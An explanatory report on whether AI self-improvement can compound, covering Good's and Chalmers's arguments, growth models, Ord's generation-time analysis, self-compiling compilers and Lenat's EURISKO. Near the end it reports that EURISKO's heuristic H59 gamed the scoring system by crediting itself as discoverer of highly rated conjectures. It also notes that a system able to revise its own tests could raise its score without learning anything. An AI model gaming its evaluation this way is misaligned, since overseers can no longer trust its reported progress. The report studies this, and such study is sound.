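# Can Self-Improvement Compound Indefinitely? Diminishing Returns in Optimising Optimisers, and the Gene-Pool Analogy

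## What it means for an optimiser to improve itself

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which a system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. A program that writes programs could, in principle, write a better version of itself, which could then do the same more skilfully. Researchers have argued since the 1960s about what such a loop would produce. Some expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI improving AI drives a rapid and self-sustained rise in capability, while others expect the gains to shrink until further rounds add very little. The question has recently become a practical one for AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). By "leads" the company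 meant that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, still under human supervision.

### Optimisers and their levels

An optimiser is any process that searches a space of possibilities for ones that score well on some criterion. It does not need a mind or intentions. Natural selection is an optimiser whose criterion is reproductive success. The algorithm that trains a neural network is another, since it searches for settings of the network's internal numbers that give few errors. A research team looking for a better battery is also an optimiser.

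In such a process, the object level is what gets improved, and the meta level is what improves it. In evolution, the object level includes cats, with their claws, eyes and reflexes, and the meta level consists of mutation, the mixing of parents' genes and natural selection. The meta level is far simpler here, because a few rules cover inheritance while nobody has a full description of a cat. Improvements also tend to stay on the object level. For example, sharper claws help a cat raise more kittens but do not change how claws evolve.

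Science has a similar structure. Theories and instruments build on one another at the object level, as when a better telescope leads to better astronomy, but the human brain that invents and judges them has the same basic anatomy as the brains of the first farmers. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "protected level" for the part of an improving process that does the optimising and never itself changes. In rare cases, though, a product of the process does change how the process works. Sexual reproduction evolved, and it changed evolution by bringing together useful genes from separate lines of descent. Writing and the experimental method changed how people think, although they left the design of the brain alone.

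Meta-optimisation is the use of an optimiser to improve an optimiser, possibly itself. Not every gain a system makes for itself counts as self-improvement. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of a program that buys more memory. Such a program runs better but is no better at improving itself. To qualify, it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) applies a similar test to present AI systems. Repeated optimisation qualifies only if its gains strengthen the capacity for later gains.

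Most AI systems that improve themselves cannot alter the test that decides whether a change is an improvement. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all of them study "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator such as a suite of software tests. The system may rewrite its answers, its training data or its own code. If it could also revise the test, it could raise its score without learning anything.

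### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic case for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which is often dated 1965. His argument has four steps.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than humans can.
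4. There would then be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The last step, which Good thought followed "unquestionably", depends on a hidden premise that each machine in a line of successors can design a better one. Suppose that humans build the first ultraintelligent machine, M1. By definition M1 is a better designer than any human, and humans were able to design M1, so M1 should be able to design a better machine, M2. (Even this assumes that a better machine is possible, and that M1's superior skill would not merely produce equally good machines sooner and more cheaply.) But Good's definition compares machines only with people, so it does not follow that M2 can design a better M3, and an explosion needs M3, M4 and many more successors.

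### The proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) states this premise explicitly and strengthens it. He calls a system AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ if it is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, human or artificial, and δ the ratio of AI₁'s intelligence to AI₀'s. If every AIₙ creates an AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent by at least the factor δ, enough steps lead to AI++. If δ is 1.1, a gain of 10% per generation, intelligence increases more than a hundredfold in 49 generations.

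The induction needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This is a stronger premise than Good's hidden one. Chalmers describes a line of machines in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that line designs a better one, as Good's argument requires, but there is no explosion because the gains total only about 21%.

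Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only within some class of systems, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. An upper limit on intelligence is therefore not an objection by itself unless it is close to the human level, and Chalmers sees little reason to think that evolution stopped just short of such a limit.

Diminishing returns are harder to dismiss, and Chalmers counts them as perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles. He replies that small differences in ability can have large effects on design. Alan Turing was not very different from an average human, yet he could design a computer while the average human could design nothing of importance. The example gives only weak support, because Turing and the average human faced the same problems at the same time, whereas each machine in Chalmers's sequence faces the problems its predecessors could not solve. In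 *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish are caught first, so fishing gets harder even if the angler's skill stays the same. Chalmers measures a designer by the most intelligent system it can create, so the thesis holds only if each generation's extra skill keeps up with the extra difficulty. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between fields of research.

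The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers concedes that for nearly any measure on which the argument succeeds, there is a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. One could avoid this problem by replacing intelligence with a narrower ability that a system can use to increase that same ability, such as programming. The argument must then also assume that programming ability correlates with the abilities people care about. A self-improvement loop could produce ever better programmers that were not much better at medicine or diplomacy.

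### Four claims about the loop

Discussions of self-improvement often treat four claims as one: that improvement continues for many rounds, that it never stops, that it has no ceiling (a level it approaches but never passes), and that it accelerates. If a program starts with a score of 10 and revises itself in rounds, some of these claims can be true of it while others are false.

| Points gained in successive rounds | Many rounds | Never stops | No ceiling | Accelerates |
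|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in each of 50 rounds, then none | yes | no | no | no |
| 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on | yes | yes | no | no |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 and so on | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 10, 20, 40, 80 and so on | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 10, 20, 40, then none | no | no | no | for three rounds |

The program whose gains halve each time never stops improving but never reaches 30, while the program that stops after 50 rounds finishes at 510. Whether a process ever stops is therefore a poor guide to how far it goes, and a ceiling on improvement matters mainly because of how high it is. An intelligence explosion requires improvement that is fast and lasts long enough to carry AI far beyond its starting point, but that improvement doesn't have to be endless.

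Growth can accelerate for a while and then slow. Thorstad's example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model from 1960 fitted the trend with a curve that reached infinity in 2026, but the 2019 United Nations projections that Thorstad cites have population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) likewise allows that an acceleration in AI progress may be self-sustaining at one point and still not last, because the feedback behind it can weaken as people, data or computing power run short.

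"Accelerates" also has two meanings. The program that gains 10, 20 and 40 points accelerates in absolute terms because each gain is larger than the last, but its relative growth is constant at 100% per round. The distinction matters because steady relative growth can be slow. Thorstad calculates that at 2% a year, a thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years. The table uses the absolute sense. Cunningham and colleagues use the stricter, relative sense, and speak of self-sustaining acceleration only where the percentage growth rate rises as the technology improves, with no additional researchers or computers. Even a loop with equal gains per round speeds up over calendar time if each round is shorter than the one before.

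### Competing uses of the term

In 2026 people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from weak feedback to runaway growth. In May, Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2026) used it for AI's contribution to speeding up AI research, and said Anthropic was reporting early signs of this. A month later, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reserved the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and added, "We are not there yet". The two reports are consistent because they define the term differently. Clark has used both definitions, and *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes his names for them, "prosaic" for a compounding speedup of the labs' work and "maximalist" for the autonomous successor.

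Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that everyone uses "self-improvement" to mean that a model's capabilities feed back to some extent into improving models, but that people disagree about how much. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) requires only that AI systems contribute to their own improvement. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) sets a stricter condition, that a system be good enough to design a more powerful version of itself, which is then better at AI development.

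Other definitions include a rate of growth. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff. He calls it recursive only if the loop closes, each generation of models yields bigger improvements than the last, and the loop continues without losing efficiency. He expects friction to prevent these conditions from being met. Yampolskiy likewise describes a truly recursive system as one that, in theory, escapes diminishing returns and makes ever larger improvements. Under such definitions, a loop that slowed down would never have counted as recursive self-improvement, so the wording settles what should be a question of fact.

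Cunningham and colleagues point out that fully automating AI research would not be enough to cause an explosion. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough, progress would slow even with AI systems doing all the work. The speed of progress is also an unreliable sign of a self-amplifying loop. In the mathematical model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), rapid progress can come from other sources, and a loop can begin to amplify its own gains before progress visibly accelerates.

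From here on, this report uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, to mean that a system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. People may take part in this loop, and it may slow down or stop. "Intelligence explosion" means a rapid, self-sustained rise in capability driven by AI improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues use the phrase for a stronger claim, that capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

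### The gene-pool argument

The usual objection to Good's picture is that returns diminish, and an analogy with animal and plant breeding suggests one reason why they might. A breeder who selects the best of each generation makes quick progress at first, but can only choose among the variants in the population, and selection uses them up. According to the gene-pool argument, self-improving AI is in the same position, and its gains must stall once it has exhausted the variation it selects from.

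## When repeated gains add up without limit

If a system's gains shrink from round to round, as the gene-pool argument predicts, whether its progress has a ceiling depends on how fast they shrink. Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds 10 points, and let the gain ratio k be each round's gain divided by the previous round's gain. If k stays constant at a value below 1, the total gain approaches 10/(1 − k) but never exceeds it.

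| Gain ratio k | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.98 | 20.00 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 65 | 99.5 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 500 | none |
| 1.1 | 159 | 11,639 | none |

Small differences in k matter most when k is just below 1. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the ceiling from 20 to 25, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the ceiling from 100 to 1,000.

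The total can also grow without limit when every gain is smaller than the last, because k may rise towards 1. Suppose round n adds 1/n, so the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The third and fourth gains together exceed 1/2, and so do the next four, the next eight and every later group twice as long as the one before. The total therefore eventually passes any number, but very slowly. It takes 12,367 rounds to pass 10 and more than 272 million to pass 20. At one round a day, that is about 34 years and 746,000 years respectively. If round n adds 1/n² instead, the total never reaches 1.65.

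### The reactor comparison

The speed of growth depends on how long each round takes as well as on the gain ratio. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in a reactor leads to an average of k new neutrons. While k was below 1, the neutron level rose a little each time the team pulled out an absorbing rod, then settled. Once k reached 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

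Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without them k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away. If all the neutrons had come out immediately with k still at 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times faster.

Yudkowsky uses the reactor to introduce three views of AI, though he says he is not arguing by analogy. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1, perhaps because each equal step in performance requires exponentially more computing. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy, and AI gradually speeds up growth. An "intelligence explosion" has k well above 1 and short rounds, since an AI can rewrite its software without waiting for a new chip factory.

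His arithmetic for the fizzle is too pessimistic. He writes that if w units of work return log(w) units, reinvestment gives log(w + log(w)) and so on, a sequence that converges quickly. If w is 1,000, the first return is 6.908 and the second is 6.915. But this sequence adds only the latest return to the original 1,000. A system that kept all its earlier returns would gain about 7 units in each early round and slightly more in later ones, so its total would grow without limit. It would still fizzle in practice, because reinvestment would barely raise its rate of progress.

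The value of k doesn't have to stay constant either. *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML* points out that returns to intelligence depend on the problem and on the level already reached. For example, returns are zero for a program that already plays noughts and crosses perfectly.

### The growth exponent

Many models of self-improvement replace separate rounds with a continuous equation, dA/dt = cAᵖ. Here A is capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and c sets the pace. The growth exponent p describes how strongly progress responds to capability, so doubling A multiplies the speed of progress by 2ᵖ. The table shows systems that all start at A = 1 and initially grow at 10% a year.

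| p | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 0 (a straight line) | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 12 | 36 |
| 1 (exponential) | 2.7 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | infinite |
| 2 | infinite | – | – |

When p is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as capability rises. When p is 1, the rate stays constant. When p is above 1, the rate climbs so steeply that A reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised that setting p to 2 was enough to produce one. His *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) showed that bringing p closer to 1 postpones the singularity but doesn't remove it. In the table's terms, it arrives after 10 years if p is 2, after 100 if p is 1.1 and after 1,000 if p is 1.01.

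Few people, if any, expect a real capability to become infinite at the singularity, the date when the equation gives an infinite value. The equation must stop describing the world before then, but it may still describe much of the earlier growth well.

None of these systems has a ceiling, even the one with p = −1, whose progress slows as it improves. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) develops more general equations in which growth can level off. Ord notes that the lack of a ceiling is a by-product of the simple formula, so it is not evidence that real progress would continue.

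The same research field can have p below 1 with human researchers and above 1 with artificial ones. In a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, L researchers improve the level of technology, A, at a speed proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β). The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is positive because they find the easier ideas first. With a fixed number of researchers, p is 1 − β, which is below 1.

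Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and let A be the efficiency with which they use computing power. Doubling A then doubles the number of researchers, so p rises to 1 + λ − β. If λ were 0.7 and β 0.4, automation would raise p from 0.6 to 1.3, even though ideas would still be getting harder to find as quickly as before. Whether λ exceeds β in AI research is an empirical question. Ord adds that this would be a "labour explosion", with more researchers of the same ability, and that the model leaves out any increase in their intelligence.

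### A test for strong feedback

A process can use its own products without gaining much from them. Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) describes a man who earns $100,000 a year and spends it all. He then buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500 as well. His past earnings have raised his income, but only once. His total earnings after t years are 100,500t dollars instead of 100,000t, so they still grow linearly. Yudkowsky compares a compiler that speeds up its own code once to this single bond. If the man instead puts $100,000 into bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, his capital grows exponentially, at 4% a year.

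Yudkowsky would test whether a loop is strong by adding capability from outside and seeing whether the rate of progress jumps. Suppose the man unexpectedly receives $10,000. The windfall makes no lasting difference to his income if he buys a $100 bond every year regardless, but it raises his income if he always invests half of any money he finds.

Yudkowsky applied the test to the chipmaker Intel, whose engineers design new chips on computers that contain earlier ones. He guessed, without inside knowledge, that computers from ten years in the future would shorten the time these engineers needed to double computing power only from 18 months to about 17. A commenter replied that engineers could not design modern chips without modern computers to simulate them. Yudkowsky contrasted Intel's engineers with imaginary ones who were software running on the chips they designed. Chips from six doublings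 ahead would make the imaginary engineers think 64 times as fast, and progress would speed up 64-fold.

In the growth equation, this test measures p. Multiplying A by m multiplies the speed of progress by mᵖ and the percentage growth rate by m^(p−1). For the investor, p is 1, because investing a windfall earns him more dollars a year but his capital still grows at 4%. For the simulated engineers, p is 2.

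A loop with p = 0.5 would pass the test too. Quadrupling its capability would double its speed of progress but halve its percentage growth rate. A jump therefore shows that feedback exists, but the size of the jump determines whether the percentage growth rate rises. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that growth factors can encourage one another in a loop without accelerating growth.

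### "Flatline or blow up"

Yudkowsky made the bolder argument that when an AI rewrites its own thinking, feeding a chain of improvements back into itself should make it "either flatline or blow up". In *Hard Takeoff* (2008) he added that only an exactly right law of diminishing returns would produce a soft takeoff, one slow enough for people to follow. A commenter, Phil Goetz, objected that this was convincing only if the process contained no negative feedback, which seemed unlikely. Yudkowsky asked for a plausible example of negative feedback other than diminishing returns, and asked why an AI would not simply remove the obstacle.

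Under this equation, Yudkowsky is right that steady exponential growth requires p to be exactly 1. But capability also keeps growing when p is below 1. With p = 0.9 and the same 10% start, it grows 1,024-fold in a century while its growth rate gradually falls from 10% to 5% a year. That is a soft takeoff by most standards, and it doesn't require p to be finely tuned. The system with p = 1.1 takes 50 years to grow as much. The two systems have very different long-run futures, but an observer would have decades to watch either of them.

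Another commenter objected that the pace also depends on the constant c, which can take any value. Yudkowsky replied that human timescales cover only a small part of the possible range. He argued that most places in the universe are far too hot or too cold for life, and that most AI systems would likewise improve either far too slowly for people to notice or far too fast for them to react. This is a guess about how c is distributed, and the growth equation does not support it. Goetz replied that AI would start out tied to human timescales, because people would do the early work and keep building its parts for some time.

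The effect of negative feedback depends on how quickly it grows. The system with p = 2 reaches infinity after 10 years. Subtracting a drag of 0.05A, initially half the size of the gains, only delays the singularity to about 14 years, because the gains grow as A² and soon far exceed the drag. A drag of 0.0001A³ is at first only a thousandth of the gains, but it grows faster than they do and creates a ceiling at A = 1,000. Goetz was therefore right that an obstacle too small to notice at first can prevent a blow-up, though it might not prevent an explosion. In this example, the system still multiplies its capability by 500 in just over ten years, almost as quickly as it would without the drag.

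### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Under the power-law equation, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity, but Ord shows that this is not true of growth in general. Let the speed of progress be any positive function f(A). A small rise dA then takes time dA/f(A), so the total time for A to reach infinity is ∫dA/f(A). There is a singularity only if that integral is finite.

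If f(A) is A log A, the integral is infinite. Capability then grows as a double exponential (an exponential of an exponential), which is faster than any exponential but still finite at every date. If f(A) is A (log A)² instead, the integral is finite and there is a singularity. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumed that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Growth is then exponential if computing power is proportional to knowledge, and reaches a singularity if it is proportional to the square of knowledge. He found the cases in between hard to analyse, but four years later he tried a logarithm and got the double exponential.

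Growth that never reaches infinity can be far faster than growth that does. A system that starts at A = 1 with dA/dt = 0.1A(1 + ln A) also begins by growing at 10% a year. After 30 years it has passed 190 million, while the system with p = 1.1, which is heading for a singularity, has reached only 35. After 50 years the two stand at about 10⁶⁴ and 1,024. Over the next few decades, the height of the curve therefore matters more than whether it eventually becomes vertical.

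Ord gives an example of how a real process could follow A log A. A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's output rises with the logarithm of that number because researchers benefit slightly from one another's work. Ord notes that the inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this form to a power law because it avoids getting infinite knowledge from a finite world. Within continuous equations, this form covers a very narrow range, and a system would leave that range if ideas became a little harder to find.

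### Generation time

The range becomes much wider once a model includes the time each round takes, which Ord calls the generation time. Training a new AI system or building a chip factory takes months or years, and the improvement cannot feed into the next round until that work is finished.

Suppose that each round of improvement takes one year and increases capability, A, by A². Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. These numbers grow very quickly, but each is finite. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one year, when the system with yearly rounds has only reached 2. If there is a minimum time per round, capability can't reach infinity in a finite period under any rule for the size of the gains, because the period contains finitely many rounds and each adds a finite amount.

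Ord's main theorem follows from this. Capability that rises in rounds has a singularity if and only if both the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum. Infinitely many rounds then fit into a finite period, and their combined gains carry capability past every finite level.

Ord illustrates this with two loops. In one, round n takes 1/n of a year and multiplies capability A by 2ᴬ, so capability grows as a tower of exponentials. The times add up to infinity, so there is no singularity. In the other, round n takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to capability. These times add up to about 100.6 years and the total gain has no ceiling, so there is a singularity. Yet after 100 years this loop would have completed about 10²²⁴ rounds and gained only about 516 points. A singularity in the mathematical sense can therefore be far from a practical explosion.

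Doubling time, a more familiar measure, can mislead here. If each round multiplies capability by more than the last, the doubling time shrinks towards zero even if every round takes a year. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* reaches a similar limit with a different model. Its "reproduction number" compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. If this number is above 1, small improvements amplify themselves. Adding researchers and computers speeds up that amplification only to a point. If the reproduction number is 2 and an improvement takes six months to feed back into research, its effects can at most double every six months, however much the laboratory spends.

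### What measurements can show

Measurements over a finite period cannot show whether an accelerating loop is heading for a singularity unless we assume a formula for its growth, because the integral and the sums in Ord's conditions run to infinity. For example, if monthly growth rates rise from 10% to 20% and then 30%, a power law fitted to these figures implies a singularity. But if the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and never becomes infinite.

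Even precise measurements would not help much near the borderline. Gains of 1/n add up without limit, while gains of 1/n^1.01 never total more than about 100.6. At the hundredth round, the gain ratio is 0.9901 for the first series and 0.9900 for the second, a difference too small for anyone to measure in AI progress. Ord still counts a measured p above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and a p below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also look at how p is changing and how far the generation time can fall. The same caution applies to the reproduction number in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. A value above 1 means only that improvements are amplifying now. If a research approach has a limit, the number falls back below 1 as capability approaches that limit.

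The shape of the curve also depends on the choice of scale, as Chalmers conceded about his own argument. In chess's Elo rating system, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. If a program gains 400 points a decade, its rating rises linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially, by a factor of ten each decade.

A singularity depends less on the choice of scale than other features of growth do. Replacing A with its square root turns p = 0.5 into p = 0, and replacing it with its square turns p = 0.5 into p = 0.75, but neither change can move p from one side of 1 to the other. A logarithmic scale can make faster-than-exponential growth look exponential, but it cannot remove a singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity.

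This no longer holds when one of the two scales has a maximum. A machine that fails once in 100 tasks is 99% reliable, and one that fails once in 1,000 is 99.9% reliable. If a machine never fails, its average time between failures is infinite, but its reliability is only 100%. Ord gives a similar warning about METR's "time horizon", which rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in human working time. A system with an infinite time horizon would perform flawlessly on tasks of that kind, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

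### Solomonoff's doublings

In the best-known route to a singularity, each round of improvement takes less time than the last. Suppose researchers take two years to double computing speed, and are themselves programs running on the computers they improve. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years and both of Ord's conditions hold.

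Ord takes this toy version from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, whose own model was more gradual. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) supposed that the cost of computing halves every four years with human researchers alone, and that society spends a fixed amount each year on artificial ones. The more researchers there are, the faster the cost falls and the more new ones the same money buys. His equations reach infinity after 4.62 years if a year's spending, at the starting price, buys as much research capacity as the whole human field of computer science, and after 21.51 years if it buys a hundredth of that. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations had broken down, but he thought a hundredfold expansion of the research community very likely. Yudkowsky used the simpler series of doublings in the 1990s, and in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*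 (1998) he called it an illustration of positive feedback, not a plausible scenario.

The series no longer holds if there is a minimum generation time. Suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because engineers need that long to make and test new chips. The first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth would have taken three weeks, but now it and every later doubling take a month each, so growth becomes ordinary exponential growth. The table gives the speed after each doubling, with and without the minimum.

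| Time since start | No floor | One-month floor | Six-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 years | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 years | infinite | 64 | 16 |
| 5 years | – | 262,144 | 64 |
| 6 years | – | about 1.07 billion | 256 |

The floor removes the singularity in both cases, but speed still multiplies by 4,096 every year with a one-month floor and by 4 with a six-month floor. In practice, the length of the shortest possible round matters more than the absence of a singularity. That length differs between parts of AI development. Ord estimates that a round takes decades for a new generation of chip-making machines, months for better training methods and seconds for changes to the software around a model. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the slower parts stay the same.

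Ord thinks a real explosion might begin with exponential growth at the pace of human research. Growth would then speed up as AI shortened each round of improvement, and settle into a faster exponential once the rounds could get no shorter. Eventually it would level off, for any of several reasons, such as limits on hardware or training data. He thinks even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

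## Optimisers that were turned on themselves

Programmers have turned optimisers on themselves for decades. The simplest case is an optimising compiler, where only the first round is useful. A compiler translates human-readable code into instructions a computer can run, and an optimising compiler is also designed to make those instructions run faster. Because a compiler is itself a program, it can compile its own source code.

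### A compiler that compiles itself

Suppose an optimising compiler cuts the running time of any program by 30%, and an unoptimised copy of it takes 100 seconds to compile its own source code. The copy it produces does the same job in 70 seconds. When that faster copy compiles the source code again, it emits the same instructions, so the third copy also takes 70 seconds, as does every later one.

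The reason is that an optimising compiler must not change what a program does. Here that program is the compiler itself, which turns a given source file into a given set of instructions, and its speed doesn't affect which instructions it produces. Engineers rely on this when they build GCC, a widely used compiler. The standard build compiles GCC three times and reports an error if the second and third copies differ.

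The science fiction writer Ted Chiang uses this case to argue against an intelligence explosion in his New Yorker article "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". A slow compiler that writes fast code can produce a fast compiler that writes fast code, but the process then stops until a programmer thinks of new optimisations. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* quotes his wider claim that an explosion looks "less plausible" the more one examines its assumptions. The compiler is a good counterexample to the idea that any program that can improve programs can also improve itself repeatedly. It is weaker evidence about AI, because people require compilers to preserve a program's behaviour, whereas an AI system that redesigned itself would be trying to change its own behaviour.

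Yudkowsky considered a compiler that does slightly better because it has more possible optimisations than it has time to try, so a faster copy can try more of them. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, and 20% more searching finds 20% more improvement, the second pass brings the total gain to 24% and the third to 24.8%. Each gain is 0.2 times the one before (the gain ratio k), so the total never passes 25%. By the same arithmetic, a compiler whose first pass doubled its speed would have no ceiling, but only if each extra minute of searching found as much improvement as the minute before. This would not hold for a compiler that tries its most promising optimisations first.

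### EURISKO

The compiler's method of improvement never changes, but the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to build a program whose method would. His earlier program AM, from 1976, looked for mathematical concepts by making small changes to short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets gives a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Starting from set theory, AM reached numbers, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Then its progress faded. Lenat thought it needed new heuristics, the rules of thumb it used to choose which changes to try, and he decided to let a program discover those too.

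Lenat's *EURISKO* describes a program of the same name that stored its heuristics in the same format as its other concepts, so a rule that could modify a concept could also modify a rule. One heuristic was to generalise anything that had often succeeded. When the program applied it to a successful heuristic called H12, it made a variant by replacing an AND in H12's conditions with an OR. The variant passed the first, rough test of relevance more often than H12 did, but it was actually relevant no more often. EURISKO deleted it and generated several rules that would have prevented the mistake. After trials it kept two of them in some form, including one against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, and so learned something about how to learn heuristics.

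EURISKO's most famous success came in Traveller, a science fiction wargame. Players in its national tournament had a budget of a trillion credits to design a fleet, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Each ship had about 50 parameters with ten possible values each, which allowed roughly 10⁵⁰ designs. Lenat gave EURISKO a conventional fleet of twenty large ships, each with one huge gun. The program simulated battles between variants of this fleet, compared winners with losers, and turned the differences into design rules, which it used to create the next variants.

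EURISKO's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small missile weapons. In a typical exchange of fire, the opponent sank about 15 of EURISKO's ships and lost 5 of its own 20, leaving it with 15 ships against about 81. The fleet also included a tiny, agile ship that ordinary weapons could not hit. EURISKO had found this design by accident, when a lifeboat was the only survivor of a losing fleet and shots repeatedly missed it. EURISKO won the tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game.

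The organisers then changed the rules to remove the loopholes, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet of fast, unarmoured ships. The second win is better evidence of self-improvement than the first, because most of the general heuristics still worked after many of the specific designs and design rules from 1981 had become useless or illegal. One of these heuristics was that the best choice is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme.

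Lenat helped EURISKO achieve this. The program ran for about 1,300 hours, and every twelve hours or so he removed heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. The journalist George Johnson wrote that the program had "some help from its inventor", but Lenat put his share of the credit at 60%. Nobody seems to have repeated the result independently in the decades that followed. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), an online appeal to programmers, said that Lenat had never released the source code and that his papers did not make clear how the main loop worked.

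### How EURISKO ran down

EURISKO's progress slowed in each field as it used up promising things to try. During one run, its list of Traveller tasks grew so long that the program gave the game a separate agenda. As ideas ran out, that agenda shrank, and after some days the program merged it back into its general games agenda. In mathematics, about 500 hours of running produced 200 interesting concepts and 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful heuristics specific to the field.

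Attempts at deeper self-modification went worse. Lenat wrote the program's control code, which decided what to work on next, in a form that EURISKO could edit. He reports that its edits "always resulted in bugs". EURISKO did slightly better when it replaced one Lisp equality test with a faster one elsewhere in its code. This occasionally sped the program up, but most of the substitutions introduced errors. As Lenat put it, large programs have thousands of parts in unstable balance, and a random change usually breaks something.

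Heuristics could also change the scoring system, which caused a different kind of failure. One heuristic, H59, quickly rose to almost the highest possible usefulness rating. Lenat and his colleagues found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared. The system had started with almost no protected code, and heuristics could have interfered with any safeguard they wrote, so they moved a small part of the code to where no heuristic could alter it.

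Lenat changed his mind over the years about what held such programs back. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), he and John Seely Brown wrote that learning new heuristics was much harder than they had expected, and that the way a program represents its ideas plays a crucial role. Because Lisp grew out of mathematics, many useful mathematical concepts take only a line or two to define in it, and a small change to a short definition often gives another useful concept. As AM built on its discoveries, its definitions grew to half a page, and small changes mostly produced rubbish.

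Heuristics were worse still, because in Lisp their conditions and actions could each fill more than a page. Lenat broke them into many small, labelled parts, which reduced the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and useful variants became common again. But EURISKO kept needing new kinds of parts, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

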